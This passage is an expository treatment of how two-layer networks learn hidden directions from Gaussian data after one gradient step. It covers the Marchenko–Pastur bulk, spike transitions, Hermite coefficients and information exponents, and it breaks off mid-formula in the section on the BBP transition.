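# How two-layer networks learn hidden directions from Gaussian data: a random-matrix analysis of bulk and spikes

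## The network, the target and the high-dimensional limit

A two-layer neural network takes a vector, forms many weighted sums of its entries, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum, and adds up the results using a second set of weights. It is the simplest network in which training can produce features, meaning that the first-layer weights can turn towards the few combinations of inputs that determine the answer. Random-matrix theory, the study of large matrices with random entries, describes this process quantitatively. The first-layer weights start as noise with a known spectrum, and training adds a structured component to them. Most of the spectrum stays in a continuous mass called the bulk. If a learned direction is visible in the spectrum, it appears as an isolated value outside the bulk, called a spike or outlier.

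Random-matrix theory goes back to Wishart and Wigner, and most of it concerns the eigenvalues of linear models, as Liao and Mahoney (2025) point out in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*. Analysing a neural network also requires dealing with eigenvectors and a nonlinearity. Statisticians have long studied functions that depend on only a few directions of a high-dimensional input, and Bruna and Hsu (2025) review this work in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) bring the two subjects together in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, where they calculate what a single gradient step does to the first layer. Their set-up is the reference case here.

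### The network and the target

The network has $N$ hidden neurons and computes

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(\langle x,w_i\rangle).$$

The input $x$ has $d$ coordinates. The vector $w_i$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $i$ and is column $i$ of the $d\times N$ first-layer matrix $W$. The activation is $\sigma$, for instance tanh, and the numbers $a_i$ are the second-layer weights.

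Each input $x$ is a standard Gaussian vector, whose $d$ coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. This distribution is the same in every direction. Each label is $y=f^*(x)+\varepsilon$, where $f^*$ is the target function and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise.

In a single-index model, the target depends on the input through only one direction, $f^*(x)=g(\langle x,\beta_*\rangle)$, where $\beta_*$ is a hidden vector of length 1 and the link function $g$ is a function of one variable. A multi-index model has $r$ hidden directions and a link function of $r$ variables, where $r$ stays fixed while $d$ grows. With $d=1000$, the target $\tanh(x_1)$ depends on only one of the 1000 coordinates, and $x_1+x_1x_2$ depends on two. The hidden directions need not lie along coordinate axes, and no information about them is built into the network in advance.

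The term "spiked target" refers to these few directions, not to spikes in the function's values; tanh, for example, is smooth. The inputs have no spike either. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* that the inputs are isotropic and all the structure is in how the labels depend on them. A principal component analysis of the inputs alone would therefore find nothing, however many samples it had, because only the pairing of inputs with labels carries information about $\beta_*$.

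### The training protocol

Ba and colleagues draw each entry of the initial matrix $W_0$ from a Gaussian with variance $1/d$, and each $a_i$ from a Gaussian with variance $1/N$. Every $w_i$ then has length close to 1, so $\langle x,w_i\rangle$ is close to a standard Gaussian variable. The small second layer, together with the prefactor $1/\sqrt N$, makes the network's initial output almost zero. The first gradient therefore depends on the labels and hardly at all on the network's random initial function.

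Training has two stages. First, with the second layer fixed, one or more gradient steps on the squared error change the first layer. For a single step,

$$W_1=W_0+\eta\sqrt N\,G_0,$$

where $G_0$ is the negative gradient at the start and $\eta$ is the step size. The factor $\sqrt N$ compensates for the prefactor in the network. Second, with $W_1$ fixed, ridge regression fits the second layer: it minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{N}\lVert a\rVert^2$. This problem is linear in $a$ and has a closed-form solution.

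After the gradient step, $W_1$ depends on the first batch. The second stage therefore fits the regression on fresh samples, which are independent of $W_1$. This protocol is restrictive, since ordinary training updates both layers on the same data over many steps, but it allows a clean measurement of how good the first-layer features have become.

Leaving out the first stage gives the random features model, the natural baseline. Other papers vary the protocol in small ways. *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (Moniri, Lee and colleagues, 2023) keeps both stages but starts each $w_i$ exactly on the unit sphere. Dandi and colleagues (2024) allow the first batch to be much larger than the second, with order $d^{1+\epsilon}$ samples or more, which removes most of the sampling noise from the gradient. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and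 Hassani, 2026) takes two gradient steps on the first layer, using the same batch or separate ones.

### The proportional limit and other limits

Exact formulas for a network with 1000 inputs and 2000 neurons are out of reach. The analysis instead lets the dimensions grow until random quantities settle to fixed numbers. In the proportional limit the input dimension $d$, the number of samples $n$ and the width $N$ grow together:

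$$n/d\to\psi_1,\qquad N/d\to\psi_2,\qquad 0<\psi_1,\psi_2<\infty.$$

A network with $d=1000$, $n=4000$ and $N=2000$ has $\psi_1=4$ and $\psi_2=2$. These two ratios survive in the final formulas; the dimensions themselves drop out.

Sampling noise does not vanish in this limit, which is the main difference from classical statistics, where $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows. For example, suppose we have 4000 Gaussian samples in 1000 dimensions, and the true covariance matrix is the identity. All the true eigenvalues equal 1, but the eigenvalues of the sample covariance spread from about 0.25 to 2.25. This spread comes entirely from sampling noise, so the largest eigenvalue does not indicate a hidden direction.

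The alignment between a learned vector and a true direction is the squared cosine of the angle between them. For a random vector it is about $1/d$, or 0.001 when $d=1000$. Weak recovery, a definition of learning that makes sense in high dimensions, means that the alignment stays above some positive constant as $d$ grows. In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) use weak recovery to mark the end of the "search" phase of training, after which the descent to the true direction is fast.

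Results for different widths are not interchangeable. Moniri and Hassani distinguish three cases:

- With infinite width, $N$ is far larger than $d$ and $n$. Under the usual kernel scaling the features stay stuck at their random start, and the network behaves like a fixed kernel method.
- With linear width, $N$ grows in proportion to $d$. This is the proportional limit above. The network is large, yet its features can still move.
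- With narrow width, $N$ is far smaller than $d$.

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, keep the number of neurons constant as $n$ and $d$ grow, and their prefactor is one over the number of neurons. A weight matrix with five columns, for example, has only five singular values, too few to form a bulk. They instead apply random-matrix theory to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is large even when the network is narrow.

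More than one limit can approximate a network of finite width. With 50 neurons and 1000 inputs, we could hold the ratio $\psi_2=0.05$ fixed or hold the width fixed at 50, and only a simulation can show which approximation is closer.

### Singular values and the Marchenko–Pastur law

An eigenvector of a square matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Singular values also measure stretching, but they are defined for rectangular matrices too. A matrix maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the half-lengths of its axes. For example, the matrix that sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(2,0)$ has singular values 2 and 1. The nonzero eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ are the squares of the nonzero singular values of $W$.

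The simplest spike comes from adding a rank-one term to the identity. For a unit vector $u$, the matrix $I+\theta uu^\top$ has eigenvalue $1+\theta$ in the direction $u$ and 1 in every other direction. A learned direction enters the weights in much the same way, except that the rank-one term is added to noise instead of the identity and has to be large enough to stand out from it.

The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the shape of that noise. In the form that Liao and Mahoney state, it concerns a $p\times m$ matrix $Z$ of independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, as $p/m\to c$. The eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top/m$ fill an interval with edges

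$$E_\pm=(1\pm\sqrt c)^2$$

and with density $\sqrt{(x-E_-)(E_+-x)}/(2\pi c x)$ between them. If $c>1$, a fraction $1-1/c$ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero. The entries need not be Gaussian; light tails are enough.

For the initial weights, $W_0^\top W_0$ is such a matrix with $c=N/d=\psi_2$. **The singular values of $W_0$ therefore extend up to $1+\sqrt{\psi_2}$.** At $\psi_2=2$ this upper edge is about 2.41, and the smallest non-zero singular value is about 0.41. Half of the eigenvalues of $W_0^\top W_0$ are zero because 2000 columns cannot be independent in 1000 dimensions. A structured addition to $W_0$ pushes a singular value out of this bulk only if it exceeds a threshold, called the BBP transition (after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché).

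We measure the size of a matrix by its operator norm, which is its largest singular value, and by its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries or, equivalently, of its squared singular values. For $W_0$ with $N=2000$ and $\psi_2=2$, the operator norm is about 2.4 and the Frobenius norm about 45. A rank-one matrix has only one non-zero singular value, so its two norms are equal. A rank-one update of norm 3 therefore exceeds the operator norm of $W_0$ but is only about 7% of its Frobenius norm. Such an update can dominate one direction of the spectrum while barely changing any individual weight.

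### The resolvent and the Stieltjes transform

The resolvent of a symmetric matrix $M$ is $Q(z)=(M-zI)^{-1}$, defined for every number $z$ that is not an eigenvalue. Its average diagonal entry is the Stieltjes transform,

$$m(z)=\frac1p\operatorname{tr}Q(z)=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{1}{\lambda_i-z},$$

where $p$ is the size of $M$ and the $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues. If $M$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 3, then at $z=-1$ the resolvent has entries $1/2$ and $1/4$, and $m(-1)=3/8$.

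The same matrix shows why the resolvent is the more useful of the two objects. For a unit vector $v=(v_1,v_2)$,

$$v^\top Q(z)v=\frac{v_1^2}{1-z}+\frac{v_2^2}{3-z}.$$

This expression diverges at the eigenvalue 3, and the coefficient of the diverging term is $v_2^2$, the squared cosine between $v$ and the corresponding eigenvector, which measures their alignment. The trace averages over directions, so the Stieltjes transform gives the locations of the eigenvalues but not the directions of the eigenvectors. Liao and Mahoney write the alignment in the general case as a contour integral of $v^\top Q(z)v$ around the eigenvalue of interest.

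For large random matrices the Stieltjes transform solves an equation with no randomness left in it. In the Marchenko–Pastur case the equation is quadratic:

$$cz\,m^2-(1-c-z)\,m+1=0.$$

Its discriminant is $z^2-2(1+c)z+(1-c)^2$, which is negative exactly when $z$ lies between $(1-\sqrt c)^2$ and $(1+\sqrt c)^2$. For these $z$, the solution has a nonzero imaginary part, which divided by $\pi$ gives the density. The two endpoints are therefore the edges of the bulk.

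With $c=\psi_2=2$ and $z=-1$, the linear term drops out, leaving $m=1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$. If every eigenvalue equaled the average of 1, $m$ would be 0.5. The difference comes entirely from the noise. Negative values of $z$ arise in ridge regression, which inverts a matrix of the form $M+\gamma I$. This inverse is the resolvent at $z=-\gamma$, so formulas for the resolvent lead to formulas for test error.

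In this example the deterministic equivalent of $Q(z)$, the non-random matrix that can stand in for it, is $m(z)I$. The replacement is valid for normalised traces, for single entries of $Q(z)$, and for expressions $v^\top Q(z)v$ with $v$ chosen independently of the matrix. It can fail when $v$ depends on the matrix, because $Q(z)-m(z)I$ does not shrink to zero in operator norm. At $\psi_2=2$ and $z=-1$, $v^\top Q(z)v$ is about 0.707 for a fixed unit vector but $1/(5.83+1)\approx0.15$ for the top unit eigenvector of $W_0^\top W_0$. The risk of this error is another reason why the protocol requires fresh data.

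### Hermite coefficients

The activation and the link function are nonlinear, and Hermite polynomials split each of them into parts that do not interfere under the Gaussian distribution. The first few are

$$H_0=1,\quad H_1=z,\quad H_2=z^2-1,\quad H_3=z^3-3z.$$

For a standard Gaussian $z$, the mean of $H_j(z)H_k(z)$ is zero when $j\neq k$ and $k!$ when $j=k$. The Hermite coefficients of the activation are

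$$c_k=\frac{1}{k!}\,\mathbb E[\sigma(z)H_k(z)],\qquad \mathbb E[\sigma(z)^2]=\sum_k k!\,c_k^2,$$

and $c^*_k$ denotes the same coefficients for the link function of a single-index target. Moniri and colleagues use this normalisation. Liao and Mahoney, like Bruna and Hsu, divide each polynomial by $\sqrt{k!}$, so their coefficients are $\sqrt{k!}\,c_k$. The linear coefficient $c_1$ is the same in both conventions.

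The function tanh, for example, is odd, so $c_0=c_2=0$. Integration by parts gives $c_1=\mathbb E[z\tanh z]=\mathbb E[\tanh'(z)]$, which Liao and Mahoney report as 0.606. Since $\tanh'=1-\tanh^2$, the mean square of tanh is $1-0.606=0.394$. The linear part contributes $0.606^2\approx0.367$, and all the higher-degree polynomials together contribute about 0.027, or 7 percent of the total.

The slope is 0.606, lower than tanh's slope of 1 at the origin, because each $\langle x,w_i\rangle$ has variance near 1. The best straight line therefore has to fit the flattened ends of the curve as well. A slope of 1 would be right if the inputs to the activation were tiny.

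Ba and colleagues require $c_0=0$ and $c_1\neq0$ for the activation. ReLU, $\max(z,0)$, meets the first condition after its mean, $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, is subtracted. They write $\mu_1$ for $c_1$ and $\mu_2$ for the root mean square of the nonlinear remainder, which is about 0.17 for tanh. Under Gaussian equivalence, this remainder acts like independent noise. In the proportional limit, the baseline, ridge regression on random features, cannot achieve a test error below the mean square of the target's nonlinear part. This lower bound is 0.027 for a tanh target. For the target $H_3$, which has no linear part, it is 6, the target's entire mean square.

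### The information exponent

The information exponent of a single-index target is the smallest $k\geq1$ with $c^*_k\neq0$. It is 1 for tanh, 2 for $z^2$ and 3 for $H_3(z)=z^3-3z$. A cubic polynomial can also have exponent 1, as $z^3$ does, because $z^3=H_3+3H_1$. Subtracting $3z$ from $z^3$ removes the part that a linear method could detect.

Ben Arous and colleagues introduced the exponent through the shape of the loss. Suppose a single neuron with the correct link function has cosine $m$ with the hidden direction. Its average product with the target is

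$$\sum_k k!\,(c^*_k)^2m^k.$$

A random start has $m\approx1/\sqrt d$, about 0.03 for $d=1000$. The slope of this sum determines which way the neuron moves. Divided by the target's mean square, this slope is about 0.93 for tanh and $3m^2\approx0.003$ for $H_3$, so the signal for $H_3$ is about 300 times weaker at the start.

Learning from a weak signal requires more samples. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that online stochastic gradient descent, which uses each sample once, needs on the order of $d$ samples at exponent 1, $d\log d$ at exponent 2, and $d^{k-1}$ at exponent $k\geq3$, up to logarithmic factors. For $H_3$ in 1000 dimensions, this is on the order of a million samples, while the example above has 4000.

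The exponent measures the difficulty for methods that correlate the labels with functions of the input. It is not a barrier for every algorithm. Bruna and Hsu explain that transforming the labels can lower it, and they call the lowest value that any transformation can reach the generative exponent. Squaring a noiseless $H_3$ label shows the effect:

$$H_3^2=H_6+9H_4+18H_2+6.$$

The squared label has a non-zero second coefficient, so squaring lowers the exponent from 3 to 2. An algorithm that uses squared labels, even indirectly, faces an easier problem than the original exponent suggests.

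### One convention for the step size

In the scaling of Ba and colleagues, the step size here is $\eta=N^\alpha$, up to a constant factor. When the target has a linear part, the signal in the first update has operator norm of order $\eta$. The useful range of $\alpha$ lies between two values.

At $\alpha=0$ the step size is constant, and the update is comparable to $W_0$ in operator norm. Each neuron moves a distance of order $1/\sqrt N$, which is small compared with its length of 1. At $\alpha=1/2$ the update is comparable to $W_0$ in Frobenius norm, and each neuron moves a distance of order 1. When $\alpha<0$, the update's effect on the test error vanishes in the limit. When $\alpha>1/2$, the update is much larger than the initial weights, and the inputs to the activation grow without bound.

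Papers that omit the compensating factor $\sqrt N$ report much larger numbers for the same step sizes. Dandi and colleagues (2024) omit it, as does *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023), where the "giant" step is proportional to the width, written $p$. The table translates between the conventions, with a dash where a paper's main analysis does not use that quantity or regime.

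| Source | $\psi_1=n/d$ | $\psi_2=N/d$ | Step at $\alpha=0$ | Step at $0<\alpha<1/2$ | Step at $\alpha=1/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues | $\psi_1$ | $\psi_2$ | constant | – | $\sqrt N$ |
| Moniri and colleagues | $1/\phi$ | $1/\psi$ | – | $n^\alpha$ | – |
| Moniri and Hassani | $1/\phi$ | – | constant | $N^{\alpha_1}$, $N^{\alpha_2}$ | – |
| Dandi and colleagues, 2024 | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\sqrt d$ | $d^{1/2+\zeta}$, with $\zeta=\alpha$ | $d$ |
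| Dandi and colleagues, 2023 | – | – | – | – | $p$ |

In the row for Dandi and colleagues (2024), the $\alpha$ in the second column is their symbol for the sample ratio, not the exponent of the step size. They cite earlier work for the constant and intermediate step sizes and analyse the largest one themselves. Moniri and colleagues invert both ratios, so more data means a smaller $\phi$ and a wider network means a smaller $\psi$. They also store $W$ as an $N\times d$ matrix, which swaps left and right singular vectors. With the $d\times N$ matrix used here, the learned direction in input space is a left singular vector.

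In the proportional limit, $n$, $d$ and $N$ differ only by constant factors, so $n^\alpha$ and $N^\alpha$ describe the same regime. The constants still matter when calculating specific values. With $N=2000$, a step of $\eta=2$ in the convention of Ba and colleagues equals $2\sqrt{2000}\approx89$ in that of Dandi and colleagues (2024).

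## How to split the first gradient into signal and noise

For a network with $d=1000$, $n=4000$ and $N=2000$, the first gradient is a matrix with two million entries. Almost all of its effect on the spectrum of the weights comes from a single rank-one term, and that term depends on the data only through the vector

$$\hat\beta=\frac1n X^\top y=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i .$$

Here $X$ is the $n\times d$ matrix with the inputs as rows, and $y$ is the vector of labels.

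### Replacing the derivative by its mean

Differentiate half the mean squared error with respect to $w_j$, reverse the sign and multiply by $\sqrt N$, as the update rule requires. This gives column $j$ of $\sqrt N G_0$, the direction in which neuron $j$ moves:

$$a_j\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(y_i-f(x_i)\bigr)\,\sigma'(\langle x_i,w_j\rangle)\,x_i .$$

The initial output $f(x_i)$ of a tanh network has a standard deviation of about $0.63/\sqrt N\approx0.014$, compared with 0.63 for the labels of a tanh target. Dropping $f(x_i)$ leaves $y_i$ in the bracket.

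The derivative $\sigma'(\langle x_i,w_j\rangle)$ is now the only factor that mixes the data with the neuron's weights. Its mean over Gaussian inputs is $\mathbb E[\sigma'(z)]=c_1$, so we can write $\sigma'=c_1+\sigma'_\perp$, where $\sigma'_\perp$ has mean zero. The constant $c_1$ comes out of the sum, and what remains of the sum is $\hat\beta$, the same vector for every neuron. Collecting the columns gives

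$$\sqrt N\,G_0=c_1\hat\beta a^\top+\Delta,\qquad W_1=W_0+\eta c_1\hat\beta a^\top+\eta\Delta .$$

The signal term moves every neuron along the same line in input space, and $a_j$ sets how far and in which direction. Since $\lVert a\rVert\approx1$, the signal term's operator norm is about $c_1\lVert\hat\beta\rVert$. Ba and colleagues note that the bounds for squared error also hold for the logistic loss and any other loss with a Lipschitz derivative.

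### Why the remainder is small

Ba and colleagues prove (their Proposition 2) that, with probability at least $1-ne^{-c\log^2 n}$,

$$\lVert G_0-A\rVert\le\frac{C\log^2 n}{\sqrt n}\,\lVert G_0\rVert,\qquad A=\frac{c_1}{\sqrt N}\hat\beta a^\top,$$

where the norm is the operator norm and $c$ and $C$ are constants.

In the mean part of the $n\times N$ matrix of derivatives, every entry equals $c_1$, so the entries add up and the operator norm is $c_1\sqrt{nN}$, about 1,710 in the example. The entries of the fluctuating part have a standard deviation of about 0.31 for tanh, but they average to zero and largely cancel in any fixed direction. If they were independent, the operator norm would be about $0.31(\sqrt n+\sqrt N)\approx34$. They are dependent, because entries in the same row share an input and entries in the same column share a neuron, but the norm is still of order $\sqrt n+\sqrt N$.

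The rest of the proof multiplies this bound by the sizes of the other factors. The norm of $X$ is of order $\sqrt n$, the largest label is at most $\log n$, and the largest $|a_j|$ is at most $\log n/\sqrt N$. Together with the prefactor $1/n$ this gives

$$\frac1n\cdot\sqrt n\cdot\sqrt n\cdot\log n\cdot\frac{\log n}{\sqrt N}=\frac{\log^2 n}{\sqrt N}$$

for the main part of $\Delta$. The neglected output $f(x_i)$ adds a term of order $1/\sqrt N$, up to logarithms. The signal has norm of order 1.

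The inequality is loose. At $n=4000$ the factor $\log^2n/\sqrt n$ is 1.09, so the bound is uninformative even with $C=1$, and the factor falls below 0.1 only at about six million samples. A rough estimate for the tanh example, based on typical labels and weights instead of the largest ones, gives $\Delta$ an operator norm near 0.01, compared with 0.41 for the signal. The structure also appears in simulations of modest size. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) plots the singular values of a tanh network's gradient with $n=750$, $d=1000$ and $N=1250$. One of them stands apart from the rest, even though the inputs are slightly anisotropic.

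The remainder's Frobenius norm is about 0.10 in the tanh example, a quarter of the signal's, and it stays at that level as the dimensions grow. But it is spread over a thousand tiny singular values. The operator norm is what matters for the spectrum, because adding a matrix moves no singular value by more than that matrix's operator norm. With a step of $\eta=N^\alpha$, the remainder can therefore shift the singular values of $W_1$ by at most order $N^{\alpha-1/2}$, up to logarithms.

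The remainder vanishes for $\alpha<1/2$. At $\alpha=1/2$ it is as large as $W_0$ in operator norm and changes the bulk, so the analysis of the largest step has to keep it. Dandi and colleagues (2024) trace the remainder to the higher-order parts of the activation.

### What the learned direction contains

The vector $\hat\beta$ is an average of the inputs weighted by their labels, which makes it a linear estimator with mean $\mathbb E[yx]$. For a single-index target, the constant and the Hermite polynomials of degree two and higher are uncorrelated with $x$, so $\mathbb E[yx]=c^*_1\beta_*$. The rest of the target affects $\hat\beta$ only as noise, as label noise does.

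The amount of noise follows from the squared length:

$$\lVert\hat\beta\rVert^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_i y_i^2\lVert x_i\rVert^2+\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i\ne k}y_iy_k\langle x_i,x_k\rangle .$$

Since $\lVert x_i\rVert^2\approx d$, the first sum tends to $(d/n)\,\mathbb E[y^2]$. The second tends to $\lVert\mathbb E[yx]\rVert^2=(c^*_1)^2$. The inner product $\langle\hat\beta,\beta_*\rangle$ tends to $c^*_1$, so the squared cosine is

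$$\frac{\langle\hat\beta,\beta_*\rangle^2}{\lVert\hat\beta\rVert^2}\;\to\;\frac{(c^*_1)^2}{(c^*_1)^2+\frac dn\bigl(\mathbb E[f^{*2}]+\sigma_\varepsilon^2\bigr)},$$

where $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the label noise. Moniri and colleagues state the square root of this formula.

**For a noiseless tanh target at $n/d=4$, the alignment is $0.367/(0.367+0.25\times0.394)\approx0.79$.** The length of $\hat\beta$ is then 0.68, and multiplying by $c_1=0.606$ gives the signal norm of 0.41 used above. The same formula gives the alignment for other targets:

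| Link function | $n/d=1$ | $n/d=4$ | $n/d=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| $\tanh z$ | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| $\tanh z$, noise variance 1 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| $z^3$ | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| $H_3(z)=z^3-3z$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row, $1/(1+d/n)$, is an upper bound for all targets. A gradient step leaves an error even when the target is linear and noiseless, because it does not invert $X^\top X$. Least squares does, so it recovers such a target exactly once $n\ge d$.

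The target's mean also counts as noise. Ba and colleagues simulate a ReLU target with noise of standard deviation 0.2 at $n/d=4$, where the formula gives 0.65. Subtracting the average label before the step would raise this to 0.72.

For $H_3$ the alignment is zero, but $\hat\beta$ still has length $\sqrt{6/4}\approx1.22$ at $n/d=4$, nearly twice its length for tanh. The rank-one term can therefore produce a spike unrelated to the hidden direction, so an outlier alone is not evidence that the network has learned anything about the target. Moniri and Hassani simulate this target with $n=40{,}000$, $d=14{,}000$ and $N=20{,}000$, and after one step the weights have a single outlier, which lies along $\hat\beta$.

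### Several hidden directions

With several hidden directions, $\mathbb E[yx]$ is a single vector, the sum of the directions weighted by their linear coefficients. Consider

$$f^*(x)=3x_1+4x_2+x_1^2-x_2^2 .$$

The target depends on both of the first two coordinates, and its quadratic part depends on each differently. But $\mathbb E[yx]=(3,4,0,\dots,0)$, so the step moves all the neurons towards $v=(0.6,0.8,0,\dots,0)$. The mean square of the target is $25+4=29$, so with $n/d=4$ and no label noise, $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert^2\approx25+29/4=32.25$. The alignment of $\hat\beta$ is 0.78 with $v$, 0.28 with the first coordinate, 0.50 with the second, and zero with the perpendicular direction $(0.8,-0.6,0,\dots,0)$.

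More data brings $\hat\beta$ closer to $v$ but never separates the two coordinates. This is a limit of taking a single step. Dandi and colleagues (2023) prove that, with $n$ proportional to $d$, one step learns at most one direction of a multi-index target. If the target has no linear part, the step learns none.

### Targets without a linear part

The higher-order information is present in $\Delta$, but it is weak. For a single-index target and a neuron of length 1, let $m=\langle w_j,\beta_*\rangle$. Integration by parts gives the exact mean of the gradient, apart from the factor $a_j$ and the small initial output:

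$$\beta_*\sum_{k\ge1}k\,k!\,c_kc^*_k\,m^{k-1}\;+\;w_j\sum_{k\ge0}(k+2)!\,c_{k+2}c^*_k\,m^k .$$

The second sum only rescales the neuron's existing weight vector. In the first sum, the $k=1$ term is the linear signal $c_1c^*_1$. Each higher degree introduces another factor of $m$, which is about $1/\sqrt d$ at random initialization.

If the target has information exponent $\kappa$, the leading term in the direction $\beta_*$ therefore has size $d^{-(\kappa-1)/2}$. The sampling noise in one neuron's gradient has length of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. The signal matches the noise when

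$$d^{-(\kappa-1)}\approx\frac dn,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n\approx d^{\kappa}.$$

Dandi and colleagues prove both directions of this estimate. If $n$ is of order $d^{\kappa-\delta}$ for any $\delta>0$, the share of each neuron's weight vector in the hidden subspace tends to zero. The neurons do align with the subspace when $n$ is of order $d^\kappa$ and the step is enlarged by a factor of $d^{(\kappa-1)/2}$ to compensate for the weak signal, provided the activation has $c_\kappa\ne0$. For example, tanh has $c_2=0, so a tanh network cannot learn the target $H_2$ in a single step, however many samples it uses.

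For $H_3$ in 1000 dimensions, the big step needs $d^\kappa$ samples, which is a billion, whereas online stochastic gradient descent needs about a million. But the big step is one average over independent samples, so many machines can compute it in parallel, while the online method must take its steps in sequence.

### Removing the linear part first

When a target has both a linear and a quadratic part, $d^2$ samples are not enough to learn the quadratic directions in one step, because the linear term is still larger by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, avoid this by estimating the constant and linear parts of the labels and subtracting them before the step. Their paper and the one by Ba and colleagues appeared within months of each other, and the one-step analysis originates from both.

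They assume a polynomial target of degree $p$ with $r$ hidden directions, a ReLU network, and an initial output of exactly zero. Weight decay in the first step cancels the initial weights, leaving only the gradient. To leading order, each neuron then points along $Hw_j$, where $H=\mathbb E[\nabla^2f^*(x)]$ is the average Hessian of the target. Their key assumption is that $H$ has rank $r$, so that these vectors span the whole hidden subspace. The example above satisfies this assumption because $H$ has diagonal entries 2 and $-2$ for the two coordinates, so neurons with different random starts move in different directions within the plane.

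Under these assumptions, the network learns the target with about $d^2r+dr^p$ samples, ignoring logarithms and a factor for how well-conditioned $H$ is. Kernel methods need about $d^p$. For $d=1000$, $r=2$ and $p=4$, the network needs about two million samples and kernel methods need about $10^{12}$. In a small experiment with $d=10$ and a target made of $H_2$ and $H_4$, the network learned both parts, while random features and the neural tangent kernel (the kernel of a network linearised around its start) fitted only the quadratic part, $H_2$.

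Damian and colleagues show why the rank condition matters by constructing polynomials that violate it and are hard to learn for any method that relies on noisy averages of the label times a function of the input. Their bound translates to about $d^{p/2}$ samples, but they call this translation heuristic because it treats random sampling errors as if an adversary had chosen them.

Dandi and colleagues tested the subtraction on a target that depends on two directions, with $d=512$. Without the subtraction, the gradient step beat a linear kernel but then stopped improving as the sample grew. With the linear part removed, the error fell below that of a quadratic kernel, although this required a network of $2d$ neurons.

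### When the split fails

**The mean derivative is zero or tiny.** Every even activation, such as $z^2-1$, has $c_1=0$, so the rank-one term disappears and $\sqrt N G_0$ has no singular value of order 1. Large initial weights can cause nearly the same problem in a tanh network, because most inputs then fall on the flat ends of the curve. If each $w_j$ had length 10, the mean derivative would drop from 0.61 to about 0.08. Sonthalia and colleagues replace $c_1$ with a separate mean $\mu_j$ for each neuron and require every $\mu_j$ to stay away from zero. The signal then remains rank-one, with $a_j\mu_j$ in place of $c_1a_j$.

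If the second-layer weights have variance 1 instead of $1/N$, the initial output is as large as the labels, and Sonthalia and colleagues show that the residual $y-f(x)$ replaces $y$ in the signal. Their theorem covers $n<d$, but the calculation for $\hat\beta$ carries over to larger samples. With a tanh network and a tanh target at $n/d=4$, the random initial function adds its own linear part and noise, and the alignment falls from 0.79 to 0.39. This failure can be recognized when the top singular vector matches $X^\top(y-f(X))$ better than $X^\top y$.

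A common remedy is to create the neurons in pairs with equal $w_j$ and opposite $a_j$, which makes the output exactly zero. But the pairing also changes the bulk. At $\psi_2=2$, duplicating the columns of $W_0$ moves the bulk's upper edge from 2.41 to 2.83, so the usual Marchenko–Pastur edge no longer applies.

**The data are reused.** The bound on $\Delta$ needs $W_0$ to be independent of $X$. That holds for the first gradient, but after the step $W_1$ depends on the batch through $\hat\beta$. For a sample in that batch,

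$$\langle x_i,\hat\beta\rangle=\frac{\lVert x_i\rVert^2}{n}y_i+\frac1n\sum_{k\neq i}y_k\langle x_i,x_k\rangle\approx\frac dn\,y_i+\dots,$$

so the learned feature contains a copy of the sample's own label. For the noiseless target $H_3$ at $n/d=4$, the correlation between $\langle x_i,\hat\beta\rangle$ and $y_i$ is about 0.45 on the training batch and zero on fresh data, although $\hat\beta$ has no alignment with the hidden direction. A second layer fitted to the same batch would take this correlation for signal, which is why the protocol uses new samples there. A second gradient step on the same batch can turn the leaked labels to advantage.

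## How to tell whether the learned direction separates from the bulk of the weights

After one gradient step of constant size, the first-layer weights are

$$W_1\approx W_0+\theta\,u\,a^\top,\qquad u=\frac{\hat\beta}{\lVert\hat\beta\rVert},\qquad \theta=\eta c_1\lVert\hat\beta\rVert,$$

up to a remainder whose operator norm vanishes in the proportional limit. The matrix $W_0$ is noise with singular values up to $1+\sqrt{\psi_2}$. The update has a single non-zero singular value, $\theta$, because $\lVert a\rVert\approx1$. The sum has a singular value outside the bulk exactly when $\theta>\psi_2^{1/4}$.

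This threshold is below the operator norm of the noise. With as many neurons as inputs, the noise has operator norm 2, but an update of norm 1.1 produces a spike.

### The transition in covariance matrices

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, worked out the effect for Gaussian samples whose true covariance has all eigenvalues equal to 1 except for a fixed number of them. Let $\ell$ be the largest true eigenvalue and $c\le1$ the ratio of variables to samples. The largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance tends to

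$$(1+\sqrt c)^2\ \text{ if }\ \ell\le1+\sqrt c,\qquad \ell\Bigl(1+\frac{c}{\ell-1}\Bigr)\ \text{ if }\ \ell>1+\sqrt c .$$

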